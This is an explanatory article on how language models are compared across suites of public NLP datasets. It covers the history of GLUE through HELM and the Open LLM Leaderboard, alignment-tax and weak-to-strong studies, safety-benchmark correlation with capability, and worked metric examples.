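# Comparing language models on a mixed suite of public NLP datasets

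## What is a multi-task evaluation suite?

A multi-task evaluation suite is a collection of varied public datasets that researchers use to score and rank language models. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The same model can sort product reviews, shorten a news story and answer questions about a contract, and no single test covers all of these tasks. Since the late 2010s, researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the part of computer science that deals with human language) have therefore combined existing tests into suites and published the results as leaderboards, tables that list models from best to worst.

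A *dataset* is a fixed collection of inputs with reference answers that anyone may use. A *task* is what the model has to do with the inputs, such as classify or summarise them. Two datasets can share a task. For example, a model may have to label film reviews in one dataset and tweets in another as positive or negative. A *metric* is the rule that turns a model's outputs on a dataset into a number. A *suite* is a set of datasets, a metric for each, and a rule for combining the results into a single number for each model, called its *aggregate score*. Many papers use "benchmark" for both a dataset and a whole suite, and "task" or "scenario" where "dataset" would be more exact.

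Here is one invented item for each of four common tasks.

| Task | Input | Reference answer | Usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | "The kettle leaked on day two and the shop ignores my emails." Positive or negative? | Negative | Accuracy, the share of items labelled correctly |
| Sentence similarity | "A man is repairing a bicycle." / "Someone is fixing a bike." How close in meaning, from 1 to 5? | 4.6, the average of several people's ratings | Correlation between the model's ratings and people's |
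| Summarisation | A 600-word news story about a bridge | "The council will close Mill Bridge until March to replace its cables." | ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the reference |
| Question answering | "The ferry ran from 1911 until the bridge opened in 1934." When did the ferry stop? | 1934 | Exact match with the reference, or word overlap with it |

The review has only one right label, but the bridge story can be summarized well in many ways, and a model will lose points for a good summary worded differently from the reference.

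### One evaluation run, step by step

Fourrier (2025), in *Panorama of LM evaluations*, slides from the company Hugging Face, whose website hosts models and datasets, reduces automatic evaluation to three stages: an input from a dataset, a prediction from the model, a score from a metric. A whole suite needs a few more. Take the review of the kettle:

1. The evaluation software picks the review from the dataset and sets the reference answer, "negative", aside.
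2. It builds a prompt, the text that the model will receive. This usually contains an instruction, perhaps a handful of solved examples (researchers call this few-shot prompting), and then the review.
3. It sends the prompt to the model and collects the output. That can be text the model writes, or the probabilities the model assigns to "positive" and "negative", in which case the likelier label counts as the answer.
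4. It compares the output with the reference. "Negative" earns one point and "positive" none.
5. It repeats this for every item and takes the average. A model that labels 190 of 250 reviews correctly has an accuracy of 76%. (Sentence similarity is an exception: a correlation exists only over the whole dataset, so there is no score for a single pair to average.)
6. It combines the results over datasets. If the same model gets 82 for similarity, 24 for summarisation and 68 for question answering, all on a scale of 100, the plain average is 62.5. That is the simplest combining rule, and not the only one.

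Small choices in steps 2 and 4 can change a score a lot. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper behind Stanford University's HELM suite, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that one model's accuracy on one dataset varied from 30% to 80% depending on the details of the prompt. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes a scoring error on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. The company's evaluation software had treated a colon as the end of the answer. Wordy models lost marks as a result, and some scored zero, though they later did decently on much harder mathematics.

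### Prompting and fine-tuning

The procedure above leaves the model unchanged. The older practice was to fine-tune the model first, continuing its training on examples from each dataset before testing it on the rest of that dataset. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) used this approach. Each of its datasets came with its own training portion, ranging from 634 to 393,000 examples. The baseline systems turned sentences into lists of numbers and passed these to a small classifier, one for each dataset. The classifier could only return a label or a rating, so there was no prompt to write and no free text to interpret.

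A fine-tuned score therefore measures how well a system learns a task from a supply of examples, while a prompted score measures what a finished model does with an instruction and, at most, a few examples. Papers have nonetheless presented the two side by side. On HellaSwag, a dataset about choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, Liang and colleagues found reported fine-tuned accuracies for some models, such as Google's T5, and prompted accuracies for others, such as OpenAI's davinci. In their own study, they gave all 30 models the same prompts with five solved examples. They conceded that better prompting would get stronger results, and that a model might do badly under their conditions but well under others.

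### From GLUE to the Open LLM Leaderboard

Later suites followed the pattern of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which combined nine existing English datasets. In two of them, a system judges the grammar or sentiment of single sentences. In three, it judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in the other four, mostly whether one sentence follows from another. Teams uploaded their systems' predictions to a website that kept some of the test answers private and ranked the systems by the simple average of their nine scores. The best baseline system in 2018 averaged 70.0. On one dataset, about what a pronoun refers to, no system did better than always giving the most common label.

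By early July 2019 the top GLUE score was 88.4, above the 87.1 that Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, cite as the estimate for people without special training. GLUE was approaching *saturation*, where the leading models all score near the highest level reachable in practice, so a dataset no longer separates them. To replace it, the SuperGLUE team collected about 30 proposals for datasets, tested them on people and on BERT, a 2018 Google model, and rejected those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for untrained people. Each dataset also needed an automatic metric that matched human judgement well, and some proposals for text generation failed this requirement. Eight datasets remained, two of them from GLUE, and the team weighted them equally because it knew of no fair way to weight them otherwise. Neither suite includes summarisation. In early 2021, models passed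 SuperGLUE's human estimate too.

Three larger suites appeared in 2022, each expanding in a different direction. BIG-bench expanded the number of datasets. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 of them, from physics problems to logic puzzles and tests of social bias. Other researchers then reduced this to BIG-Bench Hard, 23 datasets on which no language model had yet beaten the average human rater. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models scored above 90% on that selection by February 2025. It also found faults in the datasets. Eight of the 23 offer only two possible answers, so random guessing already scores well. In a dataset of geometric shapes, any drawing with three line commands was a triangle, a pattern a model could learn without any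 geometry. The paper introduced a suite that replaces each of the 23 with a harder counterpart. In its first tests, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best model specialised in reasoning averaged 44.8%, using a type of average that penalises low scores heavily.

HELM emphasises even coverage more than difficulty. Liang and colleagues first listed what one might want to measure, so that gaps would be visible, and then covered what they could. They used 16 core datasets, for tasks including question answering, summarisation and toxic comment detection, and seven kinds of measurement, one of which is accuracy. HELM raised the average share of core datasets on which a model had results from 17.9% to 96%. Previously, even T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common in their original papers. The evaluation took 4,939 runs, with about $38,000 in API fees for commercial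 models and about 19,500 GPU hours for open ones.

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, is a suite for embedding models, which produce lists of numbers instead of text. The model turns each text into a list, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search engines and other programs use these embeddings. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022), in *MTEB*, scored 33 such models on 58 datasets covering eight tasks, including classification, sentence similarity and summarisation. For classification, the software trains a small classifier on the embeddings and reports its accuracy. For summarisation, the model receives existing summaries, some written by people and some by machines. Each machine summary is scored by how close its embedding is to the nearest human one, and the metric is how well these scores track people's ratings. It doesn't measure whether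 a model can write a summary. No model came first on every task. ST5-XXL had the best overall average but scored 42.2 on document retrieval, where a model with a slightly lower average scored 50.3.

Hugging Face opened the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, after a team at the company tried to reproduce published results for several models and found it nearly impossible. The papers gave scores without the code that produced them, or used prompts tuned to raise the model's score. Hugging Face therefore ran the tests itself, with the same questions in the same order for every model, and let anyone submit an open model. About a year later it replaced the datasets, giving three reasons: models had reached human level on several of them; some contained wrong answers; and some models showed signs of *contamination*, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. The second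 version, released in June 2024, used six harder datasets, including BIG-Bench Hard, and adjusted the scores to account for random guessing.

### Where the suites stand in late 2026

Two of the best-known suites have stopped taking new results. HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will keep the code and existing leaderboards available but will add no features or new evaluations, so each leaderboard covers only models that were available when its last results were added. According to the policy, parts of the suite may also break as companies withdraw old models or change their APIs.

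The Open LLM Leaderboard ended earlier and less formally. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the page of its evaluation team, lists it among archived projects with a count of over 11,000 models, but gives no closing date or reason. It had closed by 14 March 2025, when the Hugging Face user burtenshaw posted that it was "completed, retired, dead" and welcomed the prospect of many community leaderboards sharing the work that one company had done. One user complained in a reply that people who train their own models had lost the place where they could compare them with others.

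Hugging Face has since moved the scores to the datasets themselves. Its *Community Evals* (2026) announced in February that each dataset on the site can host its own leaderboard, to which users can submit results. It also reported leading scores of above 91% on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and 94% or more on GSM8K, both of which had been in the earlier leaderboard's first version. Separate leaderboards don't show how a model does overall. Composite indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, now provide much of that overall comparison by merging results from many datasets into one number per model.

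Of the other suites, GLUE and SuperGLUE are obsolete, while MTEB still has a public leaderboard. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (November 2026) uses seven of MTEB's eight tasks. BIG-bench is now used mainly through harder benchmarks derived from it. For example, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses BIG-Bench Extra Hard to check whether skills learned in one field carry over to others. Saturation is now common across benchmarks. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks that major developers cite in their technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Keeping the test answers private, as GLUE's makers partly did, gave no protection against saturation.

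### Comparing two rankings

When Hugging Face swapped the datasets under its leaderboard, about half of the former top ten kept fairly stable places and the others did not. "Fairly stable" is vague, and anyone who wants to know how much a change of datasets matters needs a number for how far two rankings agree. The usual one is Kendall's tau. It looks at every possible pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead:

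tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Suppose one suite ranks four models A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and another ranks them A, C, D, B. The suites agree on the order of four of the six pairs (A and B, A and C, A and D, C and D) and disagree on the other two (B and C, B and D), so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. A tied pair counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement, and a common variant, tau-b, corrects the denominator for ties.

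Tau changes in large steps when there are few models. If two neighbours swap places in a list of four, tau drops from 1 to 0.67; in a list of ten, which has 45 pairs, the same swap lowers it only to 0.96. Tau also doesn't depend on where in the list the rankings disagree. Suppose a third suite ranks the four models B, A, D, C. Compared with the first suite, it reverses two pairs, A with B and C with D, so tau is again 0.33, but this time the top-ranked model has changed.

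## Why compare models on many unlike datasets instead of one?

The usual reasons for comparing models on many unlike datasets are that a general-purpose model needs evidence of generality, a system tuned to one dataset will do worse on the others, public data make results inexpensive and repeatable, and varied tasks show losses that a single score would hide. A single dataset may still look like the better choice, since two suites can rank the same four models differently, while one dataset has one metric, gives one ranking and doesn't require anyone to decide how to combine results.

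### The four arguments and their limits

A single task tests only a small part of what a general-purpose model does, and the best model on one dataset may not be the best on others. When Liang, Mai and colleagues tested 31 models for *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of HELM from 2023, GPT-4 came first overall, but the much smaller Yi 34B did best on questions about stories. More datasets add evidence of generality only if they test different abilities. If a suite already includes multiple-choice science questions, a second set of them adds far less than a set of letters to translate.

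A model can also do well on a dataset for reasons that have little to do with the task. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, a 2021 overview by Ruder, gives the example of SNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The people who wrote the second sentences fell into habits that often let a model pick the right label without the first sentence. Such a model would probably do worse on sentences from another source, so a suite offers some protection. The protection is only partial because developers can also tune a model to a whole suite, even unintentionally. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), points out that when many teams try to raise the score on a popular benchmark, they develop techniques that suit it.

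Public datasets are cheap to use because someone else has already paid for the answers. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace this kind of testing to speech recognition research in the 1980s, where shared data and automatic scoring let researchers check an idea every hour instead of about twice a year. HELM Lite reduces computation by using at most 1,000 items per dataset and only five of MMLU's 57 subjects. It is also repeatable, since anyone can read its prompts and the models' outputs online. Some of its scores were lower than the developers' own, and Liang, Mai and colleagues found it hard to explain why.

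The drawback is that developers can see the test items too. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing ones, so even a new benchmark can be contaminated from the start and produce scores that are repeatable but wrong.

The argument about hidden losses has the most direct evidence, from a study of how a model changes when people train it to be helpful.

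### Checking for side effects of training

GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, had learned to continue text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, retrained it in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
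2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs for each prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its outputs scored well with the reward model.

The contractors preferred the outputs of the final model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3's 85% of the time. The training was a clear success by that measure alone, but the results were different when the team ran its models on public datasets. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest models, with solved examples in the prompt. The middle column is for a model trained in the three stages as described, and the last column is for InstructGPT, whose training included a remedy.

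| Dataset | Task | GPT-3 | Without remedy | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Answer questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Answer questions that require counting or comparing | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of linked questions | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| WMT 2015 | Translate French into English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
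| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SST | Label film reviews as positive or negative | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE | Decide whether a statement follows from a passage | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

A team would have seen no change if it had tested only on film reviews, and a gain of almost ten points if it had tested only on RTE. Scores on the other six datasets all fell without the remedy, by as much as about 18 points.

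Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with training a model to behave as people want. Their remedy was to continue some of GPT-3's original training during the third stage. The training then maximised a sum of three terms:

reward − β × (drift from the stage 1 model) + γ × (log-probability of ordinary internet text)

The reward is the reward model's score for an output. The drift term penalises the model for moving too far from the one trained to imitate the contractors. The last term, the remedy, rewards the model for still predicting the kind of text that GPT-3 was first trained on. Setting γ to zero gives the middle column of the table. A larger β also holds the model back, but in tests on a small version, even 100 times the usual value didn't undo the losses, and the reward fell. The team used SQuAD and DROP to look for a good γ, so the recovery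 on the other datasets is better evidence that the remedy works.

The recovery was incomplete, but an average score would hide this. The plain average of the eight scores is 63.1 for GPT-3, 56.1 for the model without the remedy and 64.8 for InstructGPT. Judged by these averages, InstructGPT lost nothing, although it was still three points worse than GPT-3 at translation and two points worse on DROP. Without solved examples in the prompt, the loss on DROP was much larger. GPT-3 scored 27.5 and InstructGPT 15.2, hardly better than the 13.1 of the model without the remedy. A model that had only imitated the contractors scored 15.8, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause. Scores from a varied set of tasks should therefore be read dataset by dataset, because an average can hide a loss almost as well as a badly chosen single dataset can.

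The same study also gives evidence that public datasets don't cover everything people want from a language model, which is a reason not to rely on them too much. Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0, two large collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time. Both copies also lost most comparisons with the model trained only to imitate the contractors.

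The customers' requests explain part of this. Contractors sorted a sample of the prompts by use. The largest group, 45.6%, asked the model to write something, such as a short story. Another 11.2% asked for ideas, 8.4% were chat and 6.6% asked for a text to be rewritten. Question answering made up 15.0%, summarisation 4.2% and classification 3.5%. These last three are standard tasks in mixed suites, but together they made up less than a quarter of the prompts.

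The comparison favoured InstructGPT, which had trained on prompts from the same source. The customers were also an unusual group, since OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that began with its own employees. So the exact percentages probably don't describe how people use chatbots in 2026. But the mismatch between tests and use extends beyond that study. Bean and colleagues found that less than 10% of the benchmarks in their review used complete real-world tasks, while 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match, which can't measure the quality of a short story.

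### Testing whether a method works beyond one task

Researchers also use mixed suites to find out whether a new training method works in general or only on the dataset where they first tried it. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a problem that would arise if AI systems became much more capable than the people who supervise them. Can a supervisor who makes many mistakes train a model that makes fewer? The team let a small model play the part of the human supervisor:

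1. They trained the small model on correct labels and measured its accuracy.
2. The small model labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and a large model (the student) trained on those labels.
3. A second copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Its accuracy served as the ceiling, the best that one could expect from the student.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

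PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. In one image experiment, the supervisor, an old model called AlexNet, had an accuracy of 56.6%. A newer model, ViT-B/8, reached 74.9% with correct labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels, so its PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. Another student, ResNet-50, had a higher PGR of 0.58 but a lower accuracy of 60.7%, because it reached only 63.7% even with correct labels. We therefore can't use PGR to pick the best model, since it only measures how much a student gains from flawed labels relative to what it would gain from correct ones.

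For their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used 22 public language datasets, with topics ranging from school science to ethics and the sentiment of tweets. They turned every dataset into a series of yes-or-no questions. A multiple-choice question, for instance, became several items, each pairing the question with one possible answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was right. The team balanced right and wrong answers so that guessing would score 50% on every dataset. This common format made results easy to compare across datasets, but it removed much of the variety, leaving datasets that differ in subject but hardly at all in what the model has to do.

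On these datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. The team then added a training term that encouraged the student to trust its own predictions where they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

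The team also tried two tasks of a different kind, without which the problem might have looked close to solved. These were finding the best move in a chess puzzle and predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer. In chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. In predicting preferences, students usually recovered about 10%, and this is the task that matters most for training chatbots, because it is what a reward model does. The remedies didn't carry over well either. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, helped in chess but made little difference on the language datasets and none in predicting preferences. The team probably learned more from these two tasks, which were unlike the rest, than it would have from another twenty yes-or-no datasets.

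The 22 datasets were still useful, partly because the team adjusted the settings of their methods on only eight, so the others could show whether the methods worked on data that had played no part in their design. The extra training term did little or even some harm on a few datasets, but readers can't tell which because the published graphs number the datasets without naming them, for confidentiality. Burns and colleagues also warn that the large models had very likely seen similar science questions before the experiment, which would make the right answers easier to bring out than knowledge no human had written down.

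Later theory is consistent with these mixed results. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and attributes the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. In practice, this means that the supervisor has to be fairly good and that the student should stop training on its labels before it learns the mistakes as well. Burns and colleagues had observed the same effect. Stopping training at the best moment, which requires the correct labels, would have raised PGR on the language datasets by about 15 percentage points.

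### Separating safety from capability

A third use of the suite is as a control. Researchers have published many benchmarks for properties such as truthfulness and fairness, and developers cite them as evidence that their models are safe. But a larger model may score higher on such a benchmark simply because it is better at most things. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word to describe presenting such general improvements as progress on safety. To find out which benchmarks make this possible, they built a measure of general capability from a mixed suite.

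They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and a set of medical exam questions. They rescaled each benchmark so that the scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that differs most between models, and used this sum as each model's capabilities score. It was −7.56 for a very small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. It captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, though this doesn't prove that a single ability lies behind them. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capabilities score and their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model.

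| Safety benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
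| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four rows look like ordinary capability tests, even though researchers use QuALITY in work on supervising advanced AI. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. On the benchmarks in the last two rows, the more capable models did worse.

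It is hard to guess from a description which group a benchmark will fall into. BBQ is a dataset of questions about people from different social groups. In the first part, the text doesn't settle the answer, so a model's answers will reveal whether it relies on stereotypes. In the second part, the text contains the answer. The correlation with capability is −37.3% for the first part and 76.8% for the second. According to Ren and colleagues, developers including Google DeepMind had nevertheless reported results on the second part as a measure of safety.

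Some of the paper's conclusions go further than a correlation can support. Ren and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA measures little more than accuracy, but two different things can rise together, as height and vocabulary do in children. The 26 models also covered a very wide range of ability, and the link may well be looser among models of similar strength. Even so, if scores on a benchmark improve whenever a model gets bigger, a higher score is no evidence that the developer did anything in particular about safety. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also stress that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

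*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* uses terms from psychology to explain why such checks matter for all benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from tests of something else (discriminant validity). In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others for similar abilities.

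### Can a finite suite stand for general ability?

The main objection to mixed suites is that no collection of datasets, however large, can measure general ability. Raji and colleagues take their title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The rooms hold arbitrary things, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE and ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, are likewise treated as general but cover an arbitrary selection, and that adding more datasets would not fix this.

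They object that GLUE's datasets weren't derived from a theory of what understanding a language involves. Its makers chose from their colleagues' suggestions and dropped some for practical reasons such as licences and awkward formats, so the suite doesn't systematically test things that linguists consider basic, such as the handling of negation. They also object that it contains only English and that it mixes knowledge of the language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world. World knowledge has no end, so there is no obvious point at which a suite would have covered it. People still treat the scores as a measure of general ability. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft described one of its models' results on SuperGLUE as an important milestone toward general AI.

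HELM partly answers the complaint about arbitrary selection by listing what one might want to measure and then showing the gaps in its coverage. A deeper objection is that a suite isn't a random sample of what people might do with language. A finite sample can be representative, and a poll of a thousand people can represent a country quite well, because pollsters know who belongs to the population and can draw from it more or less at random. There is no such list of everything people might do with language, so a suite's makers use existing datasets, which exist because somebody once found them interesting or easy to score.

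Bean and colleagues provide evidence on how common such problems are in single benchmarks. They were interested in *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed these down with keyword searches and a language model, and had 29 experts read the papers that remained. Of the 445 benchmarks they kept:

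- 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of these definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- 39.3% relied at least partly on whatever data were easily available, and 12.3% relied on nothing else.
- 53.4% came with some evidence that the benchmark measured what it should.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

These figures depend on the judgement of the experts, who agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference. But the experts' coding is unlikely to explain the general finding that nearly every paper had some weakness. Combining datasets into a suite doesn't fix these weaknesses. If three datasets all test the ability to produce an answer in the right format, the suite will test it three times.

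### Narrower claims, stated in advance

Researchers can accept most of this and still use a mixed suite, as long as they claim less than "this model is better at language". Raji and colleagues grant that a suite like GLUE can show whether a model's performance generalises across the tasks it includes. Similarly, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but question its use as a test of logical reasoning.

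The three alignment studies mostly make claims of this smaller kind. To show that preference training made a model worse at something, Ouyang and colleagues only needed to compare the same model before and after training and find a drop on a task that somebody cares about. Their eight datasets didn't have to represent all of language. Showing that the training did no harm would have been much harder, since performance could always have dropped on a dataset that nobody ran. No number of successes on a suite can establish that a method works everywhere, but one clear failure is enough to refute that claim, as the chess puzzles did for Burns and colleagues.

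Stating the claim before seeing the results is important because a suite offers so many results to choose from. From the InstructGPT study, a critic could cite the scores on SQuAD and translation, while an enthusiast could cite those on RTE. Researchers can't choose results this way if they say beforehand which datasets and prompts they will use and what result would count against their claim. Keeping some datasets aside until the method is finished also helps prevent this.

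A narrow claim also has to include the conditions of the test. In HELM Lite, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which Liang, Mai and colleagues attributed to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less well. Their scoring was strict about format, so a correct answer in the wrong form could lose marks. They defended the strictness by arguing that format matters when another program has to read the output. The ranking was informative for that purpose, but it might have been the wrong way round for someone who wanted to read the answers themselves.

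## What does a score mean on each kind of task?

A score of 0.5 means something different on each kind of task. On yes-or-no questions, a model could get it by guessing. On sentence similarity, it means a moderate correlation with human ratings. On summarisation, it would be nearly three times the best result on *HELM Long Context*, a leaderboard that Stanford published in September 2025. For this leaderboard, Mai and Attia (2025) ran 11 models on 100 items from each of five datasets with very long inputs. Two datasets contain open questions, and a third contains multiple-choice questions about novels. In the fourth, the model has to summarise novels, and in the fifth, it has to find and repeat a passage from a long conversation.

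Two reference points make any score easier to interpret. The *chance level* is the score that random guessing would get. The *ceiling* is the highest score reachable in practice, given errors in the reference answers and the limits of the metric.

### Classification

The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of correct labels. If there are *k* equally common labels, guessing gets 1/*k*, so the chance level is 50% for two labels and 25% for four. The same goes for multiple-choice questions, where the model also picks from a fixed list.

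Ignoring the chance level can make a hard dataset look easier than it is. Most models scored close to chance on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. When Hugging Face counted guessing as zero, MATH and GPQA were the hardest datasets in the second Open LLM Leaderboard. On raw averages, the hardest two appeared to be MATH and MMLU-Pro.

Accuracy misleads most often when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose 10 of 100 emails to a shop are complaints. Program A labels every email "no complaint". Program B finds 8 of the 10 complaints but also flags 12 harmless emails. Two other metrics use the four possible outcomes: complaints flagged (true positives, TP), complaints missed (false negatives, FN), harmless emails flagged (false positives, FP) and harmless emails left alone (true negatives, TN).

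precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

| | Accuracy | F1 | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Program B | 86% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Program B's Matthews correlation is (8 × 78 − 12 × 2) / √(20 × 10 × 90 × 80) = 600 / 1200 = 0.5. Program A's is 0/0, which software reports as 0 by convention. Program A is useless and scores higher than program B only on accuracy.

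F1 has the weakness of depending on which label counts as positive. If harmless emails count as positive, program A gets an F1 of 0.95 and program B gets 0.92. The Matthews correlation is the same whichever label is positive, which is a good reason to prefer it for unbalanced data. GLUE used it for its dataset on whether sentences are grammatical.

The same thing happens with real models. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, asked 23 models to check exam questions for 19 kinds of writing error and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. Errors were rare, so a program that always answered "not flawed" would have had an accuracy of 0.93. Gemma-3 27B also got 0.93, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 0.86. The order reverses with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

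kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Gemma's kappa was 0.02 and Gemini's was 0.33. Gemma had probably flagged almost nothing.

### Sentence similarity

For sentence similarity, the metric is the correlation between a model's ratings and people's. The Pearson correlation uses the ratings themselves:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x is people's average rating of a sentence pair, y is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the means over the dataset. The Spearman correlation uses the same formula, with each rating replaced by its rank. Both correlations range from −1 to 1, and random ratings get about 0.

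| Sentence pair | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| **Pearson** | | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| **Spearman** | | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Model B gets a perfect score although its first rating is two points too high, because squeezing or shifting all the ratings uniformly doesn't change a correlation. Model A is never off by more than 0.4, but it reverses the order of the two dissimilar pairs and of the two similar pairs. Its Pearson correlation is still 0.98, because the large gap between the two groups mostly determines the result. A model can therefore do well on a dataset that mixes unrelated sentences with near-copies, but much worse on one where all the pairs are fairly similar.

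A correlation of 0.85 means that a straight line fitted to the model's ratings could predict 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in people's ratings. It doesn't mean the model is right 85% of the time, because no single rating counts as right or wrong. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped and we pick two sentence pairs at random, a model with a correlation of 0.85 will agree with people on which pair's sentences are closer in meaning about 82% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 it will agree about 67% of the time, and with a correlation of 0, half the time.

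The highest correlation a model can reach depends on how consistent the human ratings are. If the averages from two separate groups of raters correlate at 0.9, a model that had learned the underlying consensus perfectly would score only about 0.95, the square root of 0.9.

The choice of correlation coefficient also affects the score. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) compares BARTScore, an automatic metric for summaries, with human ratings. On one dataset, the correlation was 0.40 by Pearson, 0.36 by Spearman and 0.27 by Kendall's tau.

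### Summarisation

*Iterative Document Representation Learning Towards Summarization with Polishing* (2018) lists the three common versions of ROUGE, the usual metric for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with the reference, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Precision is the overlap divided by the length of the model's summary, and recall is the overlap divided by the length of the reference. Papers may report recall or F1, and some report recall on one dataset and F1 on another, so two ROUGE scores aren't always comparable.

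The example below uses the bridge story again, with the reference "The council will close Mill Bridge until March to replace its cables." The scores are F1.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mill Bridge will shut until March for new cables." | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| "The council will close Mill Bridge until May to replace its cables." | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| "The minister will visit Oslo in May to open its museum." | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

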